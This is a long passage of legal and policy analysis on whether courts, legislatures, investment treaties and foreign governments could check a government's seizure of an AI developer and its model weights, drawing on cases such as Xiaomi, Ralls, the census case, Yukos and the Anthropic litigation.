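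Courts' deference to the government has limits. In the last week of Trump's first term, the Department of Defense listed the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which barred Americans from investing in it. The department relied mainly on an award that the Chinese government had given Xiaomi's founder and on the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. Two months later, in *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing. He pointed out that some 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The government dropped the listing that May.

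Xiaomi won where the travelers lost partly because the statutes were different. The travel law lets the president act whenever he "finds" that admitting certain foreigners would be harmful. The law on Chinese companies defined which companies it covered, so Contreras could compare that definition with the evidence. He could see without intelligence expertise that a business award did not make Xiaomi part of an army.

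A developer accused of crossing a capability threshold would have a harder time in court than Xiaomi, because a test score is much better evidence than an award. A judge who read that a model had broken into a power grid in 13 of 20 attempts would want a strong reason to doubt the result. The weaknesses would be in the details of the test, such as switched-off alarms or an unusual harness, which a deferential judge may never examine. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority in Anthropic's Washington case was satisfied by the theoretical possibility that the company could influence the model through training and updates.

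A developer has to see the evidence before it can find the weaknesses. The main precedent is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Ralls had a right to notice, to the unclassified evidence and to a chance to rebut it before losing its property. The court did not give Ralls a right to the classified evidence, and it did not review Obama's judgment that the purchase was dangerous. Ralls eventually settled and gave up the projects.

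That court has since applied a similar rule to Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had labeled a military company. According to Judge Lin's account in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the August 2026 decision requires the government to disclose its unclassified material before acting unless it can show a particular need for urgency, which takes more than mentioning national security.

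Five weeks later, a panel of the same court let the Pentagon notify Anthropic after it had acted. The procurement law in that case has an exception for urgency. According to the D.C. Circuit opinion, an agency head who invokes it must give notice "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent problem. If Congress copied this wording into a law on AI seizures, a developer could have no chance to object until the government already had the weights.

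### Was the stated reason the real one?

In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the US census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for an agency that would request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that his explanation "seems to have been contrived" (quoted in Just Security).

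The Court also held that the law let Ross ask about citizenship and that the evidence before him supported his choice. He lost only because he had given a false reason. The ruling is the closest precedent for a case where the government uses a real danger as an excuse, because under it a developer could in principle win even if its model had crossed the threshold.

But winning this way is difficult. Courts normally review only the file an agency has compiled, and they want strong signs of bad faith before looking further. The census challengers got internal emails and testimony, without which Ross's letter from the Justice Department would have looked ordinary.

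Justice Clarence Thomas's warning about accusations of bad faith comes from his dissent in this case. He also objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted an otherwise adequate reason. His objection has merit because officials often have several motives, and judges may be quicker to find bad ones in administrations they dislike. In an AI emergency, a search for motives could also delay a justified order. Requiring strong evidence before any search begins avoids much of this bias and delay, but it also protects officials who are careful about what they write down.

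The census ruling is hard to reconcile with the one on travelers, where the Court upheld a policy despite plenty of evidence of a bad motive. *Just Security* proposes a three-part test for deciding which approach to follow:

1. Is the government making an operational judgment, such as which software the army should use, or imposing a legal penalty? Judges should defer much more to operational judgments.
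2. Does the stated danger fit the consequence, or does the penalty go further than the danger requires?
3. Does the record support the stated reason or contradict it?

The test was designed for blacklists and similar penalties, so it needs some adapting for seizures. Taking a private company's property should count as a legal penalty even if the army says it needs the model, because it is not an internal military decision. The question about fit is the most useful for a seizure, because it would flag the transfer to the interior ministry in the protester example.

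The proposal is weaker where the evidence is secret, because it would keep the strong deference of *Egan* for judgments about how much weight to give sensitive intelligence. A president could say that a classified evaluation calls for such a judgment, and so get the most deference for the kind of test that is easiest to manipulate.

Courts also face mixed motives. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government argued that China could use the app to collect data on Americans and secretly influence what they watched. TikTok argued that the concern about content was really about speech and tainted the whole law. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because the record adequately supported the conclusion that Congress would have passed it over data collection alone. The Court declined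 to set a general rule for mixed justifications.

This is the but-for test, and it helps a government that faces a real danger. But TikTok challenged an act of Congress that hundreds of legislators had voted for. It would be harder to show what one president would have done with different motives. The justices also applied the test to the law as a whole, but a judge in a seizure case could apply it to each measure separately.

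### A classified evaluation in court

Suppose an AI developer refuses to let the Pentagon use its models to monitor protests. Two months later, National Security Agency testers conclude in a classified evaluation that the developer's newest model can shut down a regional power grid. The next morning, the president orders the commerce secretary to take control of the laboratory, appoint a manager and send a copy of the model's weights to the Pentagon.

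If no statute covered the seizure, the developer would probably win without needing to see the evaluation. It would sue the secretary, as the steel companies sued Sawyer, because courts avoid giving orders directly to a president. The evaluation would matter mainly if the government claimed an emergency so grave that the president could act without Congress.

If a statute let the president take over any developer whose model, "in the president's judgment", gravely threatens critical infrastructure, the developer would lose its best argument and most of its chance to challenge the evidence. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing a naval shipyard, the Supreme Court held that judges cannot review a decision that Congress has left to the president's discretion. The law that lets courts strike down arbitrary or contrived decisions applies to agencies, not to the president. The developer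 could still bring constitutional claims, for example that the president was punishing it for its speech.

Congress could instead give the decision to the head of an agency and define the trigger precisely, for example as a model succeeding in at least 10 of 20 attacks on a defended power grid. The developer could then argue that the test grid was not defended, and a judge could understand that argument.

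| | No statute | "In the president's judgment" | Agency must find a defined capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a statute permit it? | Probably not | Yes | Only if the finding meets the definition |
| Can the developer attack the evidence? | It may not need to | Hardly at all | Yes, but the judge will defer on technical points |
| Can it attack the motive? | It may not need to | Only through constitutional claims | Yes, including by showing that the reason was contrived |

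Even under the precise law, the judge would see only part of the evidence. The government would show the evaluation to the judge in private, where only people working for the government could answer the judge's questions. The developer's lawyers would get a summary at most, unless they had security clearances and officials agreed to share more. Officials would also choose what went into the file, so it might include the score that crossed the threshold but leave out the token limit, the discarded runs and the rivals' results.

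The July hearing gave a small example of the problem. Parloff reports that when Judge Lin asked what the Anthropic executive had asked about the military operation, the government's lawyer said it was not suitable for the public record.

Judges have sometimes trusted such claims too readily. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked to see the accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading it. When the report became public decades later, it contained very little about secret equipment, though it described poor maintenance at length.

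A judge could refuse to use secret evidence and rely only on the public record, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case. This is fair to the company, but it works only if the public record contains enough evidence to decide the case. In this example nearly all the evidence of danger is classified, so a judge who ignored it might have to rule for the developer even if its model did threaten the grid.

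It would be better to give the judge help. A court could appoint its own technical expert with a security clearance and require the government to hand over the complete logs. In 2015 Congress created a similar role for outside advisers with clearances at the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. The developer also has an advantage that Ralls lacked, because it can test its own model and give the judge the results. It couldn't do that if the government took every copy, so the judge's first order should let it keep one.

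Evidence of motive would be easier to get than evidence of danger, because less of it is secret. It would be public knowledge that the company had refused the Pentagon two months before, and that the weights then went to the Pentagon. The judge could also ask whether the agency had tested rival models, which officials could answer without revealing how the tests work. A developer with a weak technical case might therefore still have a fairly strong case on pretext, if the law allowed a judge to consider it.

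### Could a ruling come in time?

When the steel companies won, the government returned their mills in working order. A court could not reverse the seizure of an AI model as fully, because the government could copy the model before returning it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy in about 27 minutes.

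Courts take much longer, even when they hurry:

| Government action | Ruling | Days between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, April 8, 1952 | Supreme Court, June 2, 1952 | 55 | Company owners won |
| Xiaomi listing, January 14, 2021 | Temporary order, March 12, 2021 | 57 | Company won |
| First emergency tariffs, February 1, 2025 | Supreme Court, February 20, 2026 | 384 | Importers won |
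| Anthropic ban and boycott, February 27, 2026 | Temporary order, March 26, 2026 | 27 | Company won |
| Anthropic procurement order, March 3, 2026 | Appeals court, September 25, 2026 | 206 | Government won |

An early victory may not last, either. A district judge ruled for the steel companies after three weeks, but an appeals court suspended his order the next day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted in November 2026 that the full appeals court would rehear Anthropic's case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would be good news for Anthropic, but it could extend the case by many more months.

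If courts reviewed a seizure only after it happened, they could order the government to delete its copy of the weights. The Federal Trade Commission has set a loose precedent by making companies delete models built with improperly obtained data. But a judge would find it much harder to confirm that the Pentagon had deleted every copy from its classified networks. The government would also keep anything it had already learned from the model, such as flaws in foreign computer systems or the names of protest organizers. Compensation would go to the company's shareholders and wouldn't help the protesters.

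Review within days would limit this damage. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day or two if the developer is likely to win and would suffer harm that no later ruling could repair, such as the copying of its weights. But the judge must also weigh the public interest, and judges usually side with the military on that question. In a 2008 case about whales, the Supreme Court lifted limits on Navy sonar training largely because it trusted the admirals' account of what they needed. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the order against Anthropic in April 2026, it treated the company's likely loss as financial. A developer facing seizure would have to persuade the judge, before the copying finished, that it stood to lose something money could not replace.

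Only review before the transfer would reliably protect the weights. Judges already approve wiretaps in advance, and they can do it quickly. But a developer that was warned could hide a copy of its model or alter the evidence. Courts have faced a similar problem with suspected terrorist groups, which might move their money if warned of a freeze. In the Northern District of California ruling, the court accepted that this risk can justify acting before a hearing.

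But money can be frozen without being spent. Similarly, the government could order the developer to immediately stop the model and preserve every copy, and a judge could then hear both sides within a few days, before anyone handed over the weights. In the power-grid example, stopping the model would remove most of the immediate danger. It would not be enough if the government urgently needed to *use* the model, for instance to repair the grid's defenses before someone else attacked. Officials would then have to convince the judge of that separate need, which the evaluation alone does not establish.

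A developer that proved pretext might still not regain control of its company. Courts often return a badly explained decision to the agency, which can reissue it with a better explanation. At the July hearing, the government asked Lin to leave its order against Anthropic in place even if she found faults in it, and its lawyer said the Pentagon would probably correct them and reach the same decision. In the census case, the administration gave up the citizenship question because it faced a deadline to print the forms. A government that already held a developer's weights would have no such deadline, so a judge who found its reason contrived should make it stop using the model while it reconsidered.

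## Can a legislature stop or end a seizure?

Congress could decide in advance how long a seizure would last by writing the terms into any law that let a president take over an AI developer. The law could let a seizure continue until Congress objected, or end it after a set time unless Congress approved it.

Suppose a president seizes a developer with the support of 45% of each chamber. Under the first rule, the majority has to pass a law to end the seizure. The president vetoes it, the majority lacks the two-thirds needed to override him, and the seizure continues. Under the second rule, the seizure ends because the president needs a majority to keep the developer.

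| Rule | How the seizure ends | Votes the president needs to keep it, if everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts until Congress objects | A new law, passed over his veto | 146 of 435 representatives, or 34 of 100 senators |
| Lapses unless Congress approves | Either chamber votes no or does nothing | 218 representatives and 51 senators (or 50 and the vice president) |

Under the second rule, delay also helps opponents of a seizure, because the seizure ends if the Speaker never schedules a vote. Under the first, a Speaker who supports the seizure could keep it going by not scheduling one.

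### How Congress lost its veto

American emergency law follows the first rule. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs the declarations that activate special powers in other laws, including the emergency economic powers law used to impose the 2025 tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) recounts how senators set up a committee to study ending President Truman's 1950 emergency, the only one they knew of, and discovered that four were in force. The resulting Act let a simple majority in both chambers end an emergency without the president's agreement.

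That lasted until *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had allowed a man from Kenya to stay in the country, and the House of Representatives voted to overrule them. The Supreme Court held that such "legislative vetoes" are unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* explains that these vetoes changed the law without passing both chambers and going to the president for signature. In 1985 Congress therefore amended the emergencies law to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto.

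The amendment's sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, thought it made little practical difference, because a president who disagreed with Congress would produce an impasse either way. But under the old rule the emergency would have been legally over during the impasse, whereas now the president keeps his powers. Congress can still use the second rule after *Chadha*, because it can give its approval through an ordinary law, which a president who wants to keep a seized developer will sign.

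President Trump's border emergency shows how much the change matters. He declared it on February 15, 2019, after Congress gave him much less money for a border wall than he had asked for. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it and the Senate agreed, 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution. On March 26 the House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Both chambers passed another resolution that September. Trump vetoed that one too, and the Senate's 53 to 36 vote to override was 7 short of two-thirds. If the emergency had needed Congress's approval, those same majorities could have ended it within weeks.

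The Act is supposed to guarantee a quick vote, with 15 days for a committee and 3 more for the full chamber. But each chamber controls its own procedure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House switched off these deadlines for later resolutions on the border emergency, and for resolutions on the Covid emergency in 2021. In March 2025 the House resolved that, for resolutions against three of Trump's tariff emergencies, the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days, so the committee's 15 days could not run out.

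By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies. Only one had become law, a 2023 resolution ending the Covid emergency, which President Biden signed.

Even a successful resolution might not help a developer much. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* requires the president to stop using emergency powers once the emergency ends, but exempts "any action taken" that is still unfinished. A government lawyer would argue that this exception covers a copy of the model weights already in a federal data center.

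### About fifty emergencies

A president might not need to declare a new emergency. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between 1979 and June 24, 2026. Going by its dates, presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them in the preceding year, and the status of several others is unclear. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a similar total. On August 26, Trump declared another over the security of the power grid, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A reasonable estimate for the number in effect in November is about 50.

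Two of the older emergencies cover foreign cyberattacks and the supply chain for information technology, and presidents have repeatedly expanded both with new orders. A president who claimed that a foreign power was about to exploit an AI model could try to build on either. An existing emergency might also satisfy the limits in H.R. 7688, the pending renewal of the Defense Production Act.

Reformers in both parties want to switch to the second rule. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Republican Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019, would have ended most new emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. It exempted emergencies that relied only on the economic powers law, the law a president would be most likely to cite against an AI developer. Committees in both chambers approved similar bills in 2024, but neither became law. According to Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers,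 explained*, Elise Wirkus and Aisha Woodward argued in January 2026 that a recent Senate hearing offered a new chance for bipartisan reform.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

A single approval vote would not stop a president whose party controls Congress. Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator" in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). Each renewal of an emergency would need a larger majority than the last, so a government would eventually need its opponents' votes.

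Suppose a president used such a law to seize a developer on February 1. Using the percentages and periods in The American Prospect, and counting them against each chamber's full membership, the timetable would be:

| Period | Approval needed | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1–14 | None | – | – |
| February 15 to April 14 | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| April 15 to June 14 | 60% | 261 | 60 |
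| June 15 to August 14 | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Every two months from August 15 | 80% | 348 | 80 |

A president whose party held 53% of each chamber could keep the developer until mid-April without a single opposition vote. To keep it until mid-June, he would have to persuade about 30 opposition representatives and 7 senators. By August, almost everybody would have to agree that the danger was real. Ackerman says he is not committed to the exact figures, and they would need adjusting for AI. Ten weeks is long enough to span an election, and far longer than it takes to copy a set of weights. The law would also have to bar the government from copying or using the model before the first vote, and from declaring a new emergency over the same facts whenever it lost a vote.

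The idea has legal weaknesses too. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a bare majority could repeal the escalator in the middle of a seizure. In 1995 the House adopted a rule requiring a three-fifths vote to raise income tax rates, but it waived the rule several times. A new Democratic majority dropped it in 2019, and Republicans restored it in 2023. Repeal would be harder in the Senate, where opponents can usually insist on 60 votes to end debate.

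Putting the rule in a constitution could make it harder to repeal, but a government might still get around it. South Africa's constitution requires a majority to extend a state of emergency the first time and 60% after that. When Covid arrived in 2020, the government instead used an ordinary disaster law that let a minister renew the measures month by month, and she did so for two years.

Ackerman was writing about terrorism, and his plan would have let the government briefly detain suspects without the evidence that courts normally require. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, criticized the plan for overlooking what is wrong with such detention. A seized developer would have a similar complaint, because for two weeks the only basis for the seizure would be the president's word.

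### Canada in 2022

Canada's Emergencies Act uses a milder version of the second rule. The government must ask both chambers to confirm an emergency, and either chamber can end it by voting no, but the powers take effect at once and continue while members debate.

In early 2022 protesters against Covid rules blocked central Ottawa with trucks for three weeks, and others closed several border crossings. On February 14 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. It banned some gatherings and told banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. It could also make towing companies remove the trucks, a small example of compelled service.

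The House of Commons approved the emergency on February 21 by 185 votes to 151. By then, police had cleared the streets and banks had frozen the accounts. Trudeau had hinted that he would treat the vote as a test of confidence in his government, so members who opposed the emergency had to weigh the risk of an election. The Senate was still debating on February 23 when the government revoked the emergency.

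Some of the most important evidence came out only afterward, at a public inquiry that the Act requires. The Act borrows its definition of a security threat from the statute that governs Canada's intelligence service. In November 2022 the inquiry heard that the service had concluded the protests did not meet that definition. The cabinet had decided it could read the same words more broadly. A government could set aside an AI testing agency's finding in the same way, and legislators might not find out until long after they had voted.

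Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, though he accepted that reasonable people could disagree. A Federal Court judge ruled in January 2024 that the government had not met it, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in January 2026, almost four years after the emergency.

The Canadian procedure was reasonably fast, since the vote took only a week, but the members who voted knew less than the judges did later. The emergency was also short. Having to face the Senate and an inquiry may have encouraged the government to end it early, but the protests were largely over by then.

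### Britain in 2025

The British Parliament has taken just one day to authorize government control of a company. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, had stopped buying enough raw materials for the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which could be ruined if they went cold. On Saturday, April 12, 2025, members returned from their Easter break, both chambers passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, and it became law that evening.

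The Act lets a minister give orders to a steel company in England if the minister considers that a plant is at risk of closing and that the public interest requires it to stay open. If the company disobeys, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and run it themselves. Jingye kept its shares but lost control of the plant, much as Danone and Carlsberg did in Russia.

Parliament had a few hours to examine the legislation. Opposition members asked for a sunset clause, but the government refused and offered regular updates instead. Parliament acted quickly enough to save the furnaces, but by passing the law without a sunset clause, it gave up its best means of forcing another debate. The government was still running the works at the end of 2025.

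The British case nonetheless weakens the argument for giving ministers a permanent power to seize AI developers. If a legislature can authorize a takeover in a day, it can wait until it has a specific company and a specific danger to consider, although in some emergencies even a day's delay could be harmful. The members also had evidence they could understand, since anyone could check whether the coal had arrived, whereas a classified claim about an AI model would be much harder to check in an afternoon.

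Congress is usually slower than a parliament where the government has a majority, but it can act quickly. It authorized military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with one dissenting vote across both chambers. The authorization had no end date, and presidents were still citing it two decades later.

### Would legislators know what they were approving?

In October 2002, Congress authorized war with Iraq by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Members had relied on a classified intelligence report that was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons, and according to later press accounts, only a handful of senators had read past its summary. Under Ackerman's escalator, both votes would have cleared the 60% stage, and the House would have fallen nine votes short at 70%. Requiring large majorities protects well against a partisan seizure, but much less well against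 one based on false evidence that both parties believe.

The executive usually holds the secrets and chooses what to show the legislature. To counter this, Ackerman proposes giving opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, with full and immediate access to documents. For an AI seizure, those committees would also need their own cleared technical staff, perhaps from a testing office inside the legislative branch. They should also hear from the developer, because a briefing given only by the officials who want the model would be a weak check.

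Most legislators cannot judge whether a test used a fair harness or token limit, but experts can say how confident they are that a model is dangerous. Members can then ask why the government has to run the model instead of switching it off, who will have access to it, and when the company will get it back. These are political questions, and members don't need technical training to tell when a minister is dodging them.

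Legislators often support their own side, but 12 Republican senators voted against a Republican president's emergency declaration in 2019. If the emergency had needed a confirmation vote to continue, their votes would have helped end it.

Many of the examples used to argue that lawmakers renew sunset clauses by habit involve no vote at all. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that Trump has extended the emergency declared after September 11 for a 25th year. Emergencies under the 1976 Act expire after a year unless the president renews them, so these extensions show the habits of presidents rather than lawmakers. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official quoted by Truthout, says renewal of a related sanctions order continued because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable".

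Congress has a mixed record when it has to vote to renew a power. It has renewed the Defense Production Act more than 50 times, often as part of a larger bill that few members wanted to defeat. But it let a disputed 2001 Patriot Act power to collect business records expire in March 2020 and did not revive it. For AI, it would help if each seizure had an expiry date, as well as the law that allows it, and if extending a seizure required a separate vote. Members would then have to defend keeping control of a particular company, which is harder to do out of habit than extending a statute with hundreds of provisions.

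### What the 2026 midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Soon after the election, CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026) gave them at least 54 Senate seats and projected 251 to 268 House seats. The new members take office in January.

Those numbers would be enough to deny approval for a seizure, but not to end one over a veto. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 22 to 39 more votes in the House and up to 13 more in the Senate to override Trump, who has said he will become "Mr. Veto". Under current emergency law, his party could lose both chambers and he could still keep his emergency powers. If the law required Congress to approve a seizure, the new majority could end one by not voting to approve it.

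Divided government helps in other ways. Both chambers can investigate, and could ask testers under oath whether the president had decided to act before they finished testing. The administration could refuse to hand over documents, and a lawsuit to get them might outlast the seizure. Congress could also refuse to pay for running a seized company. That would constrain the president, but Trump declared the border emergency to get around Congress's refusal to fully fund his border wall.

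Confirmation votes may matter more. NPR notes that cabinet nominees will now need some Democratic support. If Congress created a certifying board with a quorum and a president fired the members who disagreed with him, he could no longer count on a loyal Senate to confirm their replacements.

Democrats might still support some seizures. Some on the party's left want public ownership of AI companies, and a frightening enough incident could win over many others. But they would have good reason to insist on conditions that a Republican Congress might not ask of a Republican president, such as keeping the model away from the Pentagon or the immigration police.

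Republicans control Congress until January, and most of the Defense Production Act expires on December 11. The outgoing Congress could pass another short extension and leave the next Congress to negotiate over what the president may demand from AI developers. If it instead renews the Act until 2031, as H.R. 7688 would, Democrats will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority to amend it.

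## Can treaties, arbitrators or other governments act as a check?

A president with a loyal Congress and deferential judges would still have to deal with foreign investors, international tribunals and other governments, none of which he could dismiss. Their influence would depend mainly on who owns the seized company and what the president needs from other countries.

### How an investment treaty works

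In an investment treaty, usually between two countries, each government promises to treat the other country's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. An investor who thinks a government has broken that promise can go to arbitration instead of relying on that government's courts. Under the treaty between China and the Netherlands, for example, the investor gives notice and waits six months in case the two sides can settle. Three arbitrators usually hear the case, and each side picks one.

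Most investment treaties let a government expropriate foreign property if it acts for a public purpose, follows a fair procedure, does not discriminate and pays compensation. An investor can therefore argue that a seizure was pretextual if the government's real aim was, for example, to punish a critic, which is not a public purpose.

A state can expropriate an investment without taking legal title. LexBlog's *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* (2026) describes a case about Metalclad, an American company that Mexican authorities had stopped from operating a landfill. The arbitrators defined expropriation broadly, to include depriving an owner of the basic use of an investment without openly seizing it. Replacing a company's managers can also count. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, the owner has to show "substantial deprivation", for instance because the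 state now runs the company from day to day. Appointing a government manager at an AI developer would probably meet that standard, but suspending one model for a month probably would not.

Investors can also claim that a state denied them "fair and equitable treatment", which usually requires less interference with the company. But a state doesn't lose such a claim just because it broke its own law. One tribunal quoted by Wolters Kluwer looked for "a blatant disregard of the applicable law" or a complete lack of good faith. A minister who invented a test score would have shown both, but one who chose the test setup that gave the most alarming result might not have shown either.

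Investors who win an arbitration case against a government nearly always receive money rather than their property. Arbitrators have no police to enforce an order to return property, and the main convention on investment arbitration requires other countries to enforce only the part of an award that orders payment. Many American treaties also let a state pay damages when a tribunal tells it to return property. Money is a reasonable substitute for property such as a landfill, but a government that paid damages could still use a seized AI model.

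The cost of compensation might not deter a determined government either. A foreign fund that owned 2% of a developer worth $500 billion (both figures are invented) could claim $10 billion, about 1% of annual US military spending.

The people most affected by a seizure may have no claim under an investment treaty, because such a treaty protects only investors from the other country that signed it. An American developer with American owners could not use one against the United States and would have to rely on American courts and the Constitution's guarantee of compensation.

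Foreign shareholders' right to take a government to arbitration would depend on their nationality. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, but the United States has no treaty with Japan or the United Arab Emirates that gives investors this right. It has such treaties with Singapore, whose sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, and with South Korea, home of another Anthropic investor, SK Telecom. Alphabet, the American owner of Google DeepMind, would have no such treaty protection if Britain seized the London laboratory.

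### When a government says it acted for security

Many treaties contain an exception for measures that protect a country's "essential security interests". A government that seized an AI developer would almost certainly invoke this exception, and how closely arbitrators could examine the claim would depend largely on the exception's wording.

Two tribunals considered the same Indian decision under differently worded treaties. In 2005 Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, leased capacity on two satellites from the commercial arm of India's space agency. In February 2011 the Indian cabinet canceled the deal, saying it needed the radio spectrum for the armed forces and other public uses. By then the contract had become a political scandal, and the shareholders said security was an excuse to get out of it.

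Shareholders from Mauritius brought *CC/Devas v. India* under a treaty that allowed any action "directed to" protecting essential security. In 2016 most of the arbitrators accepted that this exception covered the 60% of the spectrum meant for military use, but they treated the cancellation of the rest as an expropriation. In *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2017), a German shareholder relied on a treaty that allowed restrictions only "to the extent necessary". The arbitrators found that India had not shown the cancellation was necessary, and India lost.

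Arbitrators could judge the parts of an AI seizure separately in the same way, accepting the order to stop a dangerous model but not the taking of the company's other products.

A World Trade Organization panel examined good faith in more depth in *Russia: Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The trade rules let a country take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security during a war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that these words left the panel nothing to review, and the United States supported that reading.

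The panel disagreed. It held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. It also held that a country must define its security interests in good faith, not relabel an ordinary trade aim as security, and that the measure must have a plausible connection to those interests. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine was obviously an emergency and the transit ban was plausibly connected to it. A plausibility test would rule out a clumsy pretext, but a government would pass it easily if it seized a developer whose model really could attack a power grid.

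| Source of the exception | Key wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| India–Mauritius treaty | Action "directed to" protecting security | India won on the military share of the spectrum only |
| India–Germany treaty | "To the extent necessary" | India lost |
| World trade rules | What a country "considers necessary", in war or emergency | Russia won, after a limited review |
| US–South Korea trade agreement | What a country "considers necessary"; arbitrators "shall find that the exception applies" | The US would win by invoking it |

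If the United States seized Anthropic and SK Telecom brought a claim, US lawyers could end the case by citing security, without presenting any evidence about the model. Singapore's agreement does not require arbitrators to accept that defense, but it does let each country judge what it "considers necessary". The United States has also rejected rulings on security before. When trade panels decided in 2022 that its steel and aluminum tariffs did not qualify for the security exception, it appealed to a body that no longer had any judges.

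### Yukos: a pretext proved, and almost nothing paid

The largest award in the history of investment arbitration was for Russia's seizure of Yukos, which the arbitrators found to be pretextual. Yukos was the country's biggest private oil producer, and its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, funded opponents of President Vladimir Putin. Police arrested Khodorkovsky in October 2003. The tax authorities then claimed that Yukos had used sham trading companies in low-tax regions to avoid tax, and billed it more than $24 billion, including fines.

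The government froze Yukos's assets, so it could not easily pay. In December 2004 officials auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, its main production unit. An unknown company that had existed for about two weeks won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days. The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026) puts the discount at the auction at more than 60%. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft acquired most of what was left.

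The arbitrators accepted that Yukos had abused some of the tax breaks, and reduced the damages by 25% because of it. But they found that Russia had mainly wanted to bankrupt the company and take its assets, not to collect tax. One of the strongest signs of this was a large bill for value-added tax on exported oil, which Russian law normally exempted. The authorities refused Yukos the exemption because its trading companies had filed the paperwork in their own names, even though for other purposes the authorities insisted that those companies were shams and the oil belonged to Yukos.

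In July 2014 the arbitrators ordered Russia to pay three former shareholders about $50 billion. According to Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*, they won under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. The shareholders were companies registered in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, although the people behind them were largely Russian. American founders who copied this structure might not be protected, because many US treaties let the government deny protection to a foreign shell company that its own citizens control.

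In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights considered much the same facts and ruled that Russia had violated Yukos's rights, partly by enforcing the tax bills too harshly. But it rejected the claim that Russia had used the tax case as a pretext to destroy the company. At the time, the court required unusually strong proof of bad faith. It later ordered Russia to pay the shareholders about €1.9 billion, which Russia has not paid.

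The shareholders who won the arbitration have had little success either. Russia fought the award in Dutch courts until October 2025, and WilmerHale's *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation* (2026) notes that proceedings in England were on hold for eight years in the meantime. In March 2026 a High Court judge in London let the shareholders pursue Russian state assets in Britain. By then the debt had grown to more than $65 billion with interest, and The Moscow Times reports that they had recovered about $1.9 million, or 3 cents for every $1,000 owed, largely by selling vodka trademarks.

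Russia is appealing in England. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Simson, 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). In November a federal court in Washington paused the shareholders' American enforcement case (Dreid, 2026, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*).

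Russia has suffered in other ways, since investors now treat it as a country where the state can seize a company. But Khodorkovsky has been in prison or exile since 2003, and Putin is still in power. A leader who seized an AI developer to stay in office could leave his successors a similar debt.

### Nexperia: a quicker kind of pressure

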